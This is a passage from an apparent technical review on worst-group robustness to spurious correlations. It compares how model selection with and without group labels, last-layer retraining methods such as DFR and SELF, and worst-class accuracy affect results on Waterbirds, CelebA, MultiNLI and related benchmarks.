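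ERM's score changed similarly on Waterbirds, from 72.6% in the first paper, which fixed the batch size at 64, to 85.5% in the second, where the best batch size was 4. On MultiNLI, the wider search did not find better settings.

The missing settings are the most likely explanation, but the papers do not prove it. Neither paper reports how the other's best ERM setting performs in its own code, so differences in implementation may also have contributed. Later papers do not agree on one value. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* lists 62.6% for ERM on CelebA, taken from Yang and colleagues. The higher value of 79.7% still depends on group labels, because Idrissi and colleagues used them to choose the setting and the epoch.

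### Results without group labels for selection

Idrissi and colleagues repeated the selection using average validation accuracy. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy each method lost and how much it retained, averaged over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate test of weak regularization.

| Method | Selected by worst group | Loss under selection by average | Remaining | Loss with weak regularization |
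|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 | 9.4 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 | 9.9 |
| RWY | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 | 6.5 |
| SUBY | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 | 8.5 |
| RWG | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 | 12.0 |
| SUBG | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 | 10.3 |

This comparison includes the ERM result missing from the JTT paper. When models are selected without group labels, JTT scores 3.5 points below ERM. JTT has two extra hyperparameters, so there are more ways to tune it badly, and average accuracy is a poor guide to setting them.

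The four methods that train without group labels score within 6.6 points of each other when group labels are used for selection. Without the labels in selection, each loses at least 13.1 points. A developer choosing between collecting validation labels and switching from ERM to a more elaborate method would therefore gain more from the labels. The choice of method still matters when no group labels are available, since RWY then scores 63.1 points and SUBY 45.2.

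Using group labels in training does not make up for selecting models without them. Group DRO uses a group label on every training example, but when selected by average accuracy it scores 65.6, 7.9 points below ordinary ERM selected with group labels. SUBG is 5.1 points below ERM in the same comparison. Few developers would face exactly this situation, because anyone with a fully labelled training set could set part of it aside for validation. The comparison is still useful because it separates the use of labels in training from their use in model selection.

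Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and less for training. Their results support this across the four benchmarks as a whole, but they report the losses only as averages, so a developer cannot tell how much the labels matter for a particular kind of data. They also test only one alternative to worst-group accuracy. Selecting models by another score that needs no group labels, such as worst-class accuracy, might lead to a smaller loss.

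### Why group subsampling is the steadiest

SUBG loses least when models are selected by average accuracy, partly because it depends less on regularization than the other methods do. When Idrissi and colleagues restricted the choice to models trained to the last epoch, without early stopping, and with the smallest weight decay, $10^{-4}$, SUBG lost 1.5 points and every other method lost at least 6.5.

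The difference between reweighting and subsampling is clearest in a linear classifier. Suppose that a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, with $y_i$ equal to $-1$ or $+1$. Logistic regression trained for long enough without a penalty then approaches the direction of the maximum-margin solution:

$$\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, \theta^\top x_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

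The weights on the examples do not appear in this problem, so giving an example 20 times the weight changes the path of training but not the solution it approaches. Reweighting therefore needs a penalty or early stopping to have a lasting effect. Subsampling removes examples, which removes constraints and can change the solution even without a penalty or early stopping.

The proof covers only linear models, but the image networks behaved similarly. On Waterbirds, where training ran for 360 epochs, the best RWG model came from epoch 3 and the best group DRO model from epoch 6, both with the strongest weight decay. The best SUBG model came from around epoch 175 with a weight decay 100 times smaller, and SUBG's accuracy stayed fairly stable through long training. The contrast is weaker on CelebA, where SUBG also did best with fairly strong weight decay and early stopping, at about epoch 8.

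Idrissi and colleagues used a small simulation to show what goes wrong without regularization. They gave a linear classifier one feature that defines the class, one spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. ERM used the spurious feature for the large groups and the noise features to memorize the minority examples, so it did badly on new minority examples. SUBG learned the feature that defines the class, and RWG did too, but only if training stopped at the right time.

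This stability matters for model selection because selecting by average accuracy tends to favour weak penalties and long training, both of which SUBG can tolerate. Even so, SUBG loses 10.4 points under selection by average accuracy and only 1.5 under weak regularization, so most of its loss must have another cause. The learning rate is one candidate, since Idrissi and colleagues found that the methods were more sensitive to it than to any other setting.

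Subsampling alone does not make a method stable. SUBY also subsamples, but it leaves the spurious correlation within each class, and it has the largest loss of any method when models are selected by average accuracy.

Idrissi and colleagues also argue that reweighting with early stopping works much like subsampling, because training stops before it has seen many of the majority examples. After $k$ random draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

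$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right).$$

By the data-balancing study's calculation, the best RWG model on CelebA has been trained on 44% of the majority examples when it stops, after three epochs. If an epoch contains as many draws as the training set has images, the share is 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three. The study's list of best settings puts the stopping point even later, at about six epochs, when the share is about 97%. RWG's resemblance to subsampling on CelebA therefore looks much weaker than the study suggests.

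### A precedent in domain generalization

Research on domain generalization had already run into the same problem. There, a model trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must work on a new one, such as images from a hospital that supplied no training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. They gave each algorithm 20 random hyperparameter settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

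They applied three selection methods. One pools held-out examples from all the training domains and picks the model with the best accuracy on them. Another leaves out each training domain in turn, measures accuracy on it and averages the results. The third, which they call an oracle, uses validation data from the test domain itself. They consider the oracle invalid for benchmarking algorithms because a developer would not normally have such data. To limit its advantage, they allowed only 20 evaluations on the test-domain data per algorithm and scored only the final checkpoint of each run.

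Carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best earlier results. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Part of that improvement may come from using a larger network, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a ResNet-50 and most earlier work on PACS used a ResNet-18. This doesn't affect the comparison among their own nine algorithms, which all used the same network.

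"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, because it requires assumptions about how the test data will differ from the training data. The paper therefore treats an algorithm as incomplete until its designers specify how to select its hyperparameters. It also asks researchers to identify any result that depends on oracle selection and not to compare it with baselines tuned without an oracle.

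Selection by worst-group accuracy resembles oracle selection in that the developer already knows which groups the final test will measure. It can also choose from more checkpoints. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues scored every epoch of every run, whereas oracle selection used 20 final checkpoints. JTT is a complete algorithm by the standard of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, because Liu and colleagues specify how to select its settings, but the algorithm then requires group labels on the validation set.

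### Selection in recent papers

Researchers have continued to use group labels to select hyperparameters, even for methods meant to work without them. In *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024) train two networks side by side. One learns the task normally and picks up the shortcut, and the other learns it with a penalty for relying on the same features. They describe the method as requiring no group labels in training or testing, but they choose the penalty strength, learning rate and $\ell_2$ regularization by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, from a grid of about 110 combinations. They acknowledge this and write that all the rival methods, including JTT, LfF and group DRO, do the same.

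*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (November 2025) selects checkpoints and tunes hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy for every method, even the eight, including ERM, that it lists as needing no group labels in training or validation. However, it copies many of its baseline results from earlier papers, and those results follow the same rule only if the original experiments did.

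Rankings obtained this way may not hold for a developer without group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues used average accuracy for model selection, the order of JTT and ERM reversed, as did the order of group DRO and SUBG.

The 2025 Evidential Alignment paper and the 2026 POTER paper test model selection without group labels, although POTER's standard version still relies on them. These papers are too few to show how common either practice is, but they show that researchers still used group labels for model selection in 2025 and 2026, including for methods that train without them.

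## Retraining the last layer with and without group labels

Most of the experiments so far used group labels on the validation set only to choose among trained models. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also uses them to retrain the last layer. It outperforms JTT with the same labels, and later papers tried to match its accuracy without some or all of those labels. Their success varies by dataset, and the best result, on Waterbirds, is due in large part to the composition of the validation set.

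### Why features learned by ERM may be enough

DFR is based on the assumption that a network trained by ERM learns features of the bird as well as the background, and that it fails on minority groups because its final layer gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds and evaluating each one on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

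| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on no images of waterbirds on land. It still classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as accurately as the network trained without backgrounds, so it must have learned features of the birds themselves.

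Much of that knowledge probably comes from ImageNet, on which all these networks were pretrained. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, but it was only 53.9% when they trained on Waterbirds without pretraining. CelebA is better evidence for the assumption, because DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of a network without pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0% on that dataset.

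Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a digit, 0 or 1, above a picture of a car or truck. The picture defined the class, and the digit was the spurious attribute. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier fitted to the network's features could tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained on the pictures alone. When the digit matched in every training image, the features were about as useful as those of a network trained only on digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy.

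### How DFR uses group labels twice

The developer first trains a network by ERM and discards its final layer. The remaining layers turn each image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50. The developer then builds a balanced set $B$ from the validation data by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds the smallest groups have 133 images, so $B$ has 532. The new final layer is a logistic regression fitted to this set:

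$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(W\phi(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big) + \lambda \|W\|_1.$$

The last term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. This matters because there are more features than examples. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 92.9% to 87.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights, because a single set may contain unrepresentative examples from the large groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is about 85% with one fit and 88.6% with an average of three.

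To choose the penalty strength $\lambda$, DFR splits the validation set in half. It fits the last layer on group-balanced sets from one half, measures worst-group accuracy on the other, and keeps the best of seven values. It then refits the layer on the whole validation set. DFR therefore uses group labels both to balance the data used to fit the weights and to tune the penalty.

The final worst-group accuracies are 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These are 6.2, 7.2, 2.1 and 0.8 points higher than the results Liu and colleagues reported for JTT, which also needs a group-labelled validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a developer who has such labels should use them to fit a model, not only for tuning.

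A control experiment supports that advice. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained all its layers on only the few hundred balanced validation images. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, higher on both than JTT, which trains on thousands of unbalanced images.

The retraining data should also be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced sets from the training data, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% with validation data. Accuracy rose to 89.0% when they kept blond men out of the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer. This suggests that a network's features for minority examples it has already fitted do not closely match its features for new ones.

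### Balancing classes instead of groups

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested whether the retraining data have to be group-balanced. Their method, class-balanced last-layer retraining, draws equal numbers of examples from each class, so it needs class labels on the held-out data but no group labels. They compared it with their own version of DFR, which used the same half of the validation set.

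The poster *Saving a Split for Last-Layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* gives the main worst-group results, and the paper adds results for retraining without balancing. Class-balanced ERM also trained on the held-out data, so it had at least as many examples as the other methods. The CivilComments results use the four coarse groups.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
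|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Retraining, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Retraining, class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| DFR (group-balanced) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

In LaBonte and colleagues' summary of these results, class-balanced retraining reaches 94% of DFR's accuracy on average. Class-balanced ERM already reaches 85%, so the share of DFR's gain over ERM that remains without group labels is more informative. All of the gain remains on Waterbirds and 93% on CivilComments, but only about a third remains on CelebA, where DFR gains 19.8 points and class-balanced retraining gains 6.5. On MultiNLI, class-balanced retraining is 4.5 points worse than ERM.

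The group counts in the validation sets explain most of this pattern. The next table shows how often retraining draws an example from one difficult group under each kind of balancing.

| Benchmark and group | No balancing | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| CivilComments: toxic, mentions an identity | 6.5% | 29.1% | 25.0% |
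| MultiNLI: entailment with negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

On CivilComments, toxic comments are rare, but more than half of them mention an identity, so balancing the classes comes close to balancing the groups. On CelebA, men are only 6% of the blond class, so nearly all the weight that class balancing adds goes to blond women. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so balancing them changes nothing.

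In a second experiment with a similar result, LaBonte and colleagues kept the size of the retraining set fixed and varied how much of it came from the worst group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 61.1% with about two blond men in the set, 78.2% with 23 and 88.7% with 92. On CivilComments, the same change shifted accuracy by less than one point. Group labels therefore help a lot on CelebA and very little on CivilComments once the classes are balanced.

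Class-balanced retraining also needs no group labels for tuning, because LaBonte and colleagues did not tune it. They took the learning rate, penalty and most other settings from earlier work on the same benchmarks. Some of those settings, including those from Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues, had been selected by worst-group accuracy. A developer with a new dataset would have no such settings to copy, so the results don't quite show how well the method works where nobody has labelled the groups.

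### Group information in the Waterbirds validation set

LaBonte and colleagues list 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, 133 waterbirds on land and 133 waterbirds on water in the Waterbirds validation set. There are more landbirds than waterbirds, but each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, unlike in the training set.

On Waterbirds, balancing the classes also makes all four groups equally frequent, so class-balanced retraining and DFR draw from practically the same distribution. Their results, 92.6% and 92.4%, are best read as two runs of one method. Even retraining without any balancing reaches 88.0%, because waterbirds on land make up 11.1% of the validation set but only 1.2% of the training set.

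The developer sees no group labels here, but the validation set still contains group information. Waterbirds images are composites, so the correlation could be deliberately broken in the validation set. Someone collecting ordinary photographs can only do that by knowing that background is the spurious attribute and checking it in each picture. A method that uses this validation set "without group labels" therefore relies on knowledge that its users may not have.

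LaBonte and colleagues trained ERM on the Waterbirds training set, with and without half the validation set (about 600 images). Without class balancing, adding these images raised worst-group accuracy from 72.4% to 81.6%. On CelebA, where the validation set has nearly the same group proportions as the training set, adding half the validation set raised it only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated their method using only training data. They trained the model on 95% of it with class-balanced ERM and retrained the last layer on the other 5%.

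| Method, training data only | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM on all of it | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| ERM on 95%, retraining on 5% | 72.4 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

The gain on Waterbirds has disappeared. Five percent of the training set is about 240 images, of which perhaps three show waterbirds on land. A separate table in the paper reports the best of four ways to split the data. Its Waterbirds result is 77.4%, still 15 points below the result with validation images.

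The even split in the Waterbirds validation set also helps with model selection, because unweighted average accuracy on this set heavily penalises reliance on the shortcut, whereas average validation accuracy on CelebA does not. Success without group labels on Waterbirds alone is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on datasets whose validation data resemble their training data.

### Why retraining on held-out data helps

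The gains on CelebA and CivilComments in the last table are still puzzling, because the 5% used for retraining has the same group imbalance as the rest. LaBonte and colleagues called these gains a "free lunch" and did not explain them. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later tested two explanations in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

The first involves neural collapse, in which a network's features for all training examples of a class converge towards the class average. Large groups dominate that average, so a final layer fitted to collapsed features would favour those groups. Features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a final layer fitted to them might approach the maximum-margin solution, which under some conditions is also the best for the worst group.

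Hill and colleagues measured collapse by

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_A$ describes how much features vary within classes, $\Sigma_R$ how much the class averages differ from each other, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The value is zero under complete collapse. An exact calculation for the image networks would take about 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated it from random vectors, which takes about 2 MiB.

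They found no collapse. After an early drop, $\mathcal{NC}_1$ stayed roughly level on all four benchmarks, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual, and its values on training and held-out data were similar. The second half of the explanation also failed, because the retrained layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin was at best moderately correlated with its test accuracy.

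The other explanation is that retraining helps when the held-out set has a better group balance than the training set. To test this, Hill and colleagues used five ratios of minority to majority examples, from 0.05 to 1, for the training data and the same five for the held-out data. They kept the classes equal and the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out ratio was higher than the training ratio, and it did harm when the held-out ratio was lower. Training with ERM at a given ratio and retraining the last layer at that ratio gave similar worst-group accuracy, with the closest match on CivilComments.

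Group balance is a good guide on three benchmarks, but on MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite other work that found the best mix for MultiNLI contains more majority than minority examples.

The explanation also holds on unmodified data. When neither stage used class balancing and the held-out data was as imbalanced as the training data, retraining was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on every benchmark. There were already signs of this in the 2023 figures from LaBonte and colleagues. When they retrained the last layer of a class-balanced CelebA network on unbalanced data, worst-group accuracy fell to 41.9%, close to the 44.5% of a network that had never been trained on balanced classes. The balance of the retraining data largely determined worst-group accuracy, regardless of what the network had trained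 on before.

Hill and colleagues attribute the remaining gains, on CelebA and CivilComments, largely to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes for ERM by drawing rare-class examples more often, which can badly damage worst-group accuracy in long training on these two datasets. Discarding examples from the larger class works better on both. Retraining only a linear layer avoids the damage, so it recovers roughly what well-balanced ERM would have achieved. A few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments still beat every version of ERM by more than one standard deviation, so the weak baseline may not explain all of the gains.

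Retraining the last layer takes little compute and can repair a network trained with badly balanced classes, so it is useful to a developer without group labels, but it does not replace knowledge of the groups.

### Choosing or weighting the retraining examples

If group balance is what matters, a method without group labels should work to the extent that it finds minority examples and gives them more weight. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues published in 2023, holds out part of the training data and weights each example by how badly the ERM network does on it. In the notation of Hill and colleagues, the weight of example $i$ is

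$$\omega_i \;\propto\; \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, \hat p_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the size of that class, and $\gamma \ge 0$ is a hyperparameter. With $\gamma = 4$, an example that the network gets badly wrong ($\hat p = 0.05$) counts about 37 times as much as one in the same class that it gets right with confidence ($\hat p = 0.95$). With $\gamma = 0$, AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining.

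AFR resembles JTT but uses a gradual weight instead of an error set, and it has the same difficulty with tuning. Fitting the last layer requires only class labels, but $\gamma$ must still be chosen. LaBonte and colleagues claim an advantage over AFR because their method has nothing to tune and so needs no group labels on the validation set.

LaBonte and colleagues developed a second method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), for datasets such as CelebA where class balancing is not enough. Its best version compares the finished ERM network with a copy saved early in training and picks the 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples on which the two disagree most. It needs class labels only for those examples, and it finetunes the existing final layer on them with the classes balanced.

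A simplified model shows why disagreement should pick out minority examples. Suppose that both networks compute the same features and differ only in how they weigh a core feature $\phi_{\mathrm{core}}$, which defines the class, and a spurious feature $\phi_{\mathrm{sp}}$. Suppose too that the two weights have the same sum in both networks, so that one network's extra reliance on the spurious feature comes at the expense of the core feature. If $\beta$ is the weight on the spurious feature, the disagreement on an example is proportional to

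$$|\beta_{\mathrm{final}} - \beta_{\mathrm{early}}| \cdot |\phi_{\mathrm{core}}(x) - \phi_{\mathrm{sp}}(x)|.$$

The two features have the same sign in majority examples and partly cancel, but they have opposite signs in minority examples, which makes the difference larger. It does not matter which network relies more on the shortcut, an advantage over JTT, which needs the early network to do worse on minority groups. On CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, SELF reaches 79.1% when it selects examples by disagreement but 62.7% when it selects the ERM network's errors.

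SELF by disagreement reaches 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. On CelebA it achieves 84% of DFR's gain over class-balanced ERM, compared with a third for class-balanced retraining. However, LaBonte and colleagues chose the number of examples, the learning rate and the early checkpoint by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set. SELF therefore needs group labels only for tuning, and a few can be enough.

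Two of its results on CelebA suggest that tuning accounts for part of SELF's gain. Blond men make up only about 2% of the examples that SELF selects, compared with 1% of the held-out data and 25% of a balanced set, so better group balance can hardly explain a gain of 16.7 points. A control version that picks its examples at random, but is otherwise tuned in the same way, reaches 80.2%, which is 6.5 points above class-balanced retraining. Tuning cannot explain all of that difference, because the random version also uses fewer examples and starts from the old final layer, and its results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the particular examples matter beyond their groups. They did not test SELF with settings chosen without group labels. The later method EVaLS addresses this gap by inferring groups for model selection.

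Hill and colleagues expect DFR to be roughly the upper limit for methods that retrain the last layer without group labels. MultiNLI is again an exception, where a version of SELF that selects the examples an early network misclassifies reached 73.3%, compared with 70.8% for DFR in the same experiments. However, this version of SELF was also tuned with group labels.

### Errors in group labels

DFR and its relatives treat group labels as correct. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, examined what happens when some are wrong. In their model there are two classes of equal size and two values of the spurious attribute. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and each majority group $\tfrac12 - \pi_0$. Annotators record the wrong attribute value with probability $p$ and always get the class right.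 The share of the data that appears to belong to a minority group is then

$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi_0\right).$$

The second term counts majority examples mislabelled as minority. Because the majority is large, even a small error rate produces many of them. With $\pi_0 = 2\%$ and $p = 5\%$, correctly labelled minority examples make up 1.9% of the data and mislabelled majority examples make up 2.4%, so more than half of the examples labelled as minority are from the majority.

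A developer who subsamples by these labels gets groups that look equal but are not. Stromberg and colleagues derive the true share of each minority group after subsampling:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\pi_0}{4}\left(\frac{1-p}{\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p}{\tfrac12 - \pi_0^{(p)}}\right).$$

For $\pi_0 = 2\%$, the formula gives these values.

| Wrong attribute labels | True share of each minority group after "balancing" |
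|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% |

An error rate of 5% already removes more than half of the intended share. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, subsampling and reweighting by group have the same worst-group accuracy when labels are wrong, and that this accuracy falls steadily as the error rate $p$ rises, until it equals ERM's at $p = 50\%$. The proof assumes a linear classifier, groups whose features have the same symmetric spread, and errors that are equally likely in every group. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on some groups than on others. Even without the proof's assumptions, label errors can put many examples from a large group into a small one. If 5% of the gender labels in the CelebA validation set were wrong, the group labelled as blond men would contain about 173 men and 144 women.

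Their own method, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), fits the last layer without group labels. It first fits a linear classifier to the network's features with a very strong $\ell_1$ penalty. They argue that on imbalanced data such a classifier keeps only the few most useful features, which are the spurious ones, and so misclassifies the minority examples. RAD therefore marks the misclassified examples as minority. DFR uses the same penalty on balanced data, but to keep the core features. RAD then fits the final layer on all the retraining data, with extra weight on the examples marked as minority.

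Stromberg and colleagues report that on several public datasets RAD outperforms methods that rely on group labels once 5% of the group labels in the training data are wrong. Part of this advantage is built in, because RAD does not train on group labels and so errors in them cannot affect its training. RAD still needs class labels to fit both classifiers and a small validation set with correct group labels to choose its hyperparameters. Stromberg and colleagues keep that set free of errors for every method, so their experiments measure how much wrong group labels harm fitting, but not how much they harm model selection.

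Wrong group labels may do less harm to selection than to retraining. The invented CelebA checkpoints from earlier had accuracies of 45% and 85% on blond men, and 88% and 91% on blond women. If the group labelled as blond men contained 144 women and 173 men, the measured accuracies would be about 65% and 88%. The first checkpoint's score is far too high, but the developer would still choose the second. Two checkpoints that differed by only a few points on blond men would be much harder to tell apart.

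## Choosing models by class labels alone: the worst-class criterion

Most experiments so far that selected models without group labels used average accuracy, but class labels allow other scores too. Yang and colleagues compared fourteen such scores and found that selecting by worst-class accuracy came within a few points of the best possible choice. This is the strongest evidence that developers can select models without group labels. However, the size of this gap depends partly on which datasets are averaged, and the gap is far larger for JTT than for most methods.

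### Two scores that need only class labels

A model's accuracy on class $y$ is the average of its accuracies on the groups in that class, weighted by their size:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_y(f) = \sum_{a} s_{a \mid y}\, \mathrm{Acc}(f, D_{(y,a)}),$$

where $s_{a \mid y}$ is the share of the class that has attribute value $a$. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of these class accuracies, and balanced accuracy is their mean:

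$$\mathrm{WCA}(f) = \min_{y} \mathrm{Acc}_y(f), \qquad \mathrm{BA}(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y} \mathrm{Acc}_y(f).$$

Poor accuracy on a rare class lowers either score but barely changes average accuracy. A class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so worst-class accuracy is never below worst-group accuracy on the same data. It can be much higher, because accuracy on a class can be high even when accuracy on one of its groups is low.

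### The benchmark and its selection test

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm, kept the one with the best validation score and retrained it with three random seeds. The datasets include the four standard benchmarks, but several of the others have no strong spurious correlation. Those are difficult because some classes or attribute values are rare, or because some attribute values are missing from the training data.

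To compare selection scores, the experiments tracked each score on the validation set during training and stopped at the checkpoint where it was best. They then measured how far that checkpoint's worst-group test accuracy fell below that of an oracle, which picks the checkpoint with the highest worst-group test accuracy. The main results report this shortfall in percentage points on six datasets.

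| Score | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

CheXpert (chest X-rays) and MIMICNotes (clinical notes, used to predict patient death) account for almost two thirds of the improvement from 15.0 to 1.8. In both, about 90% of the examples belong to one class, and the attributes, such as gender, have almost no correlation with the label. Average accuracy fails on these datasets because it lets a model neglect the rare class. Worst-class accuracy corrects this problem, which is caused by class imbalance rather than by a shortcut.

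The six datasets do not include Waterbirds. In the full results for all twelve datasets, the average losses are 2.4 points for worst-class accuracy, 3.4 for balanced accuracy and 10.2 for average accuracy. Worst-class accuracy is the best of the fourteen scores on every dataset except CelebA and CXRMultisite.

Yang and colleagues list four datasets as having spurious correlations. The next table adds Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the attribute and the label are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

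| Dataset | Cramér's V | Loss by worst-class accuracy | Loss by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| MetaShift | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.32 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| CelebA | 0.31 | 5.0 | 18.6 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy loses about 3.6 points on average across these four datasets, twice the average loss on the six datasets in the main results. Waterbirds has the strongest correlation but the smallest loss, because its validation set is evenly divided.

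CXRMultisite is a more realistic test. It combines chest X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. The validation set is a random sample of the same data, so it keeps the correlation, and choosing models by worst-class accuracy gains only 1.3 points over choosing them by average accuracy.

The losses also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points on CelebA and 10.7 on CXRMultisite. Because a loss against the oracle cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average loss suggests that many models lose almost nothing and some lose a lot.

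### The claim that the loss is under two points

The stopping test doesn't cover hyperparameters, which a developer also has to choose. Yang and colleagues address this by comparing each method's worst-group accuracy with and without group labels on the validation set, and report an average drop of less than 2% without them. If that average covers all twelve datasets, ImageNetBG and Living17 pull it towards zero because they have no attribute labels to remove.

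Methods also differ widely around this average. ERM, CVaR DRO, JTT and LfF train the same way with or without group labels, so any difference in their results comes from model selection or chance. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each loses when its model is chosen by worst-class validation accuracy instead of by an oracle that uses worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
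|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 0.0 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 14.8 |
| JTT | 0.8 | 21.7 | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| LfF | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

When models are chosen by worst-class accuracy instead of by an oracle with access to the test set, ERM loses 1.5 points on average and JTT loses 10. The oracle's unfair access explains part of these losses, but both methods' oracles have it, so it probably doesn't explain why JTT loses more. Worst-class accuracy seems to be a poor criterion for choosing JTT's extra hyperparameters on CelebA and CivilComments.

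In a smaller comparison, Yang and colleagues used group labels on the validation set instead of the oracle. They trained five language models on CivilComments and selected them by worst-group or worst-class validation accuracy. Without the group labels, ERM scored an average of 2.1 points lower and JTT 3.0 points lower, which is closer to the original claim. A single JTT result is weak evidence either way, because the individual changes ranged from a gain of 4.6 points to a loss of 11.1. JTT with the language model BERT also reached 69.6% in this comparison when selected by worst-class accuracy, but the main results give 51.0% for what appears to be the same combination.

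### Comparing methods with no group labels

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues used no group labels in training or validation and selected every model by worst-class accuracy. For methods that normally balance groups, they balanced classes instead. DFR, for example, retrained the last layer on class-balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for some of the methods. ReSample and RWY balance classes throughout training, while CRT does so only when it retrains the last layer, using training data.

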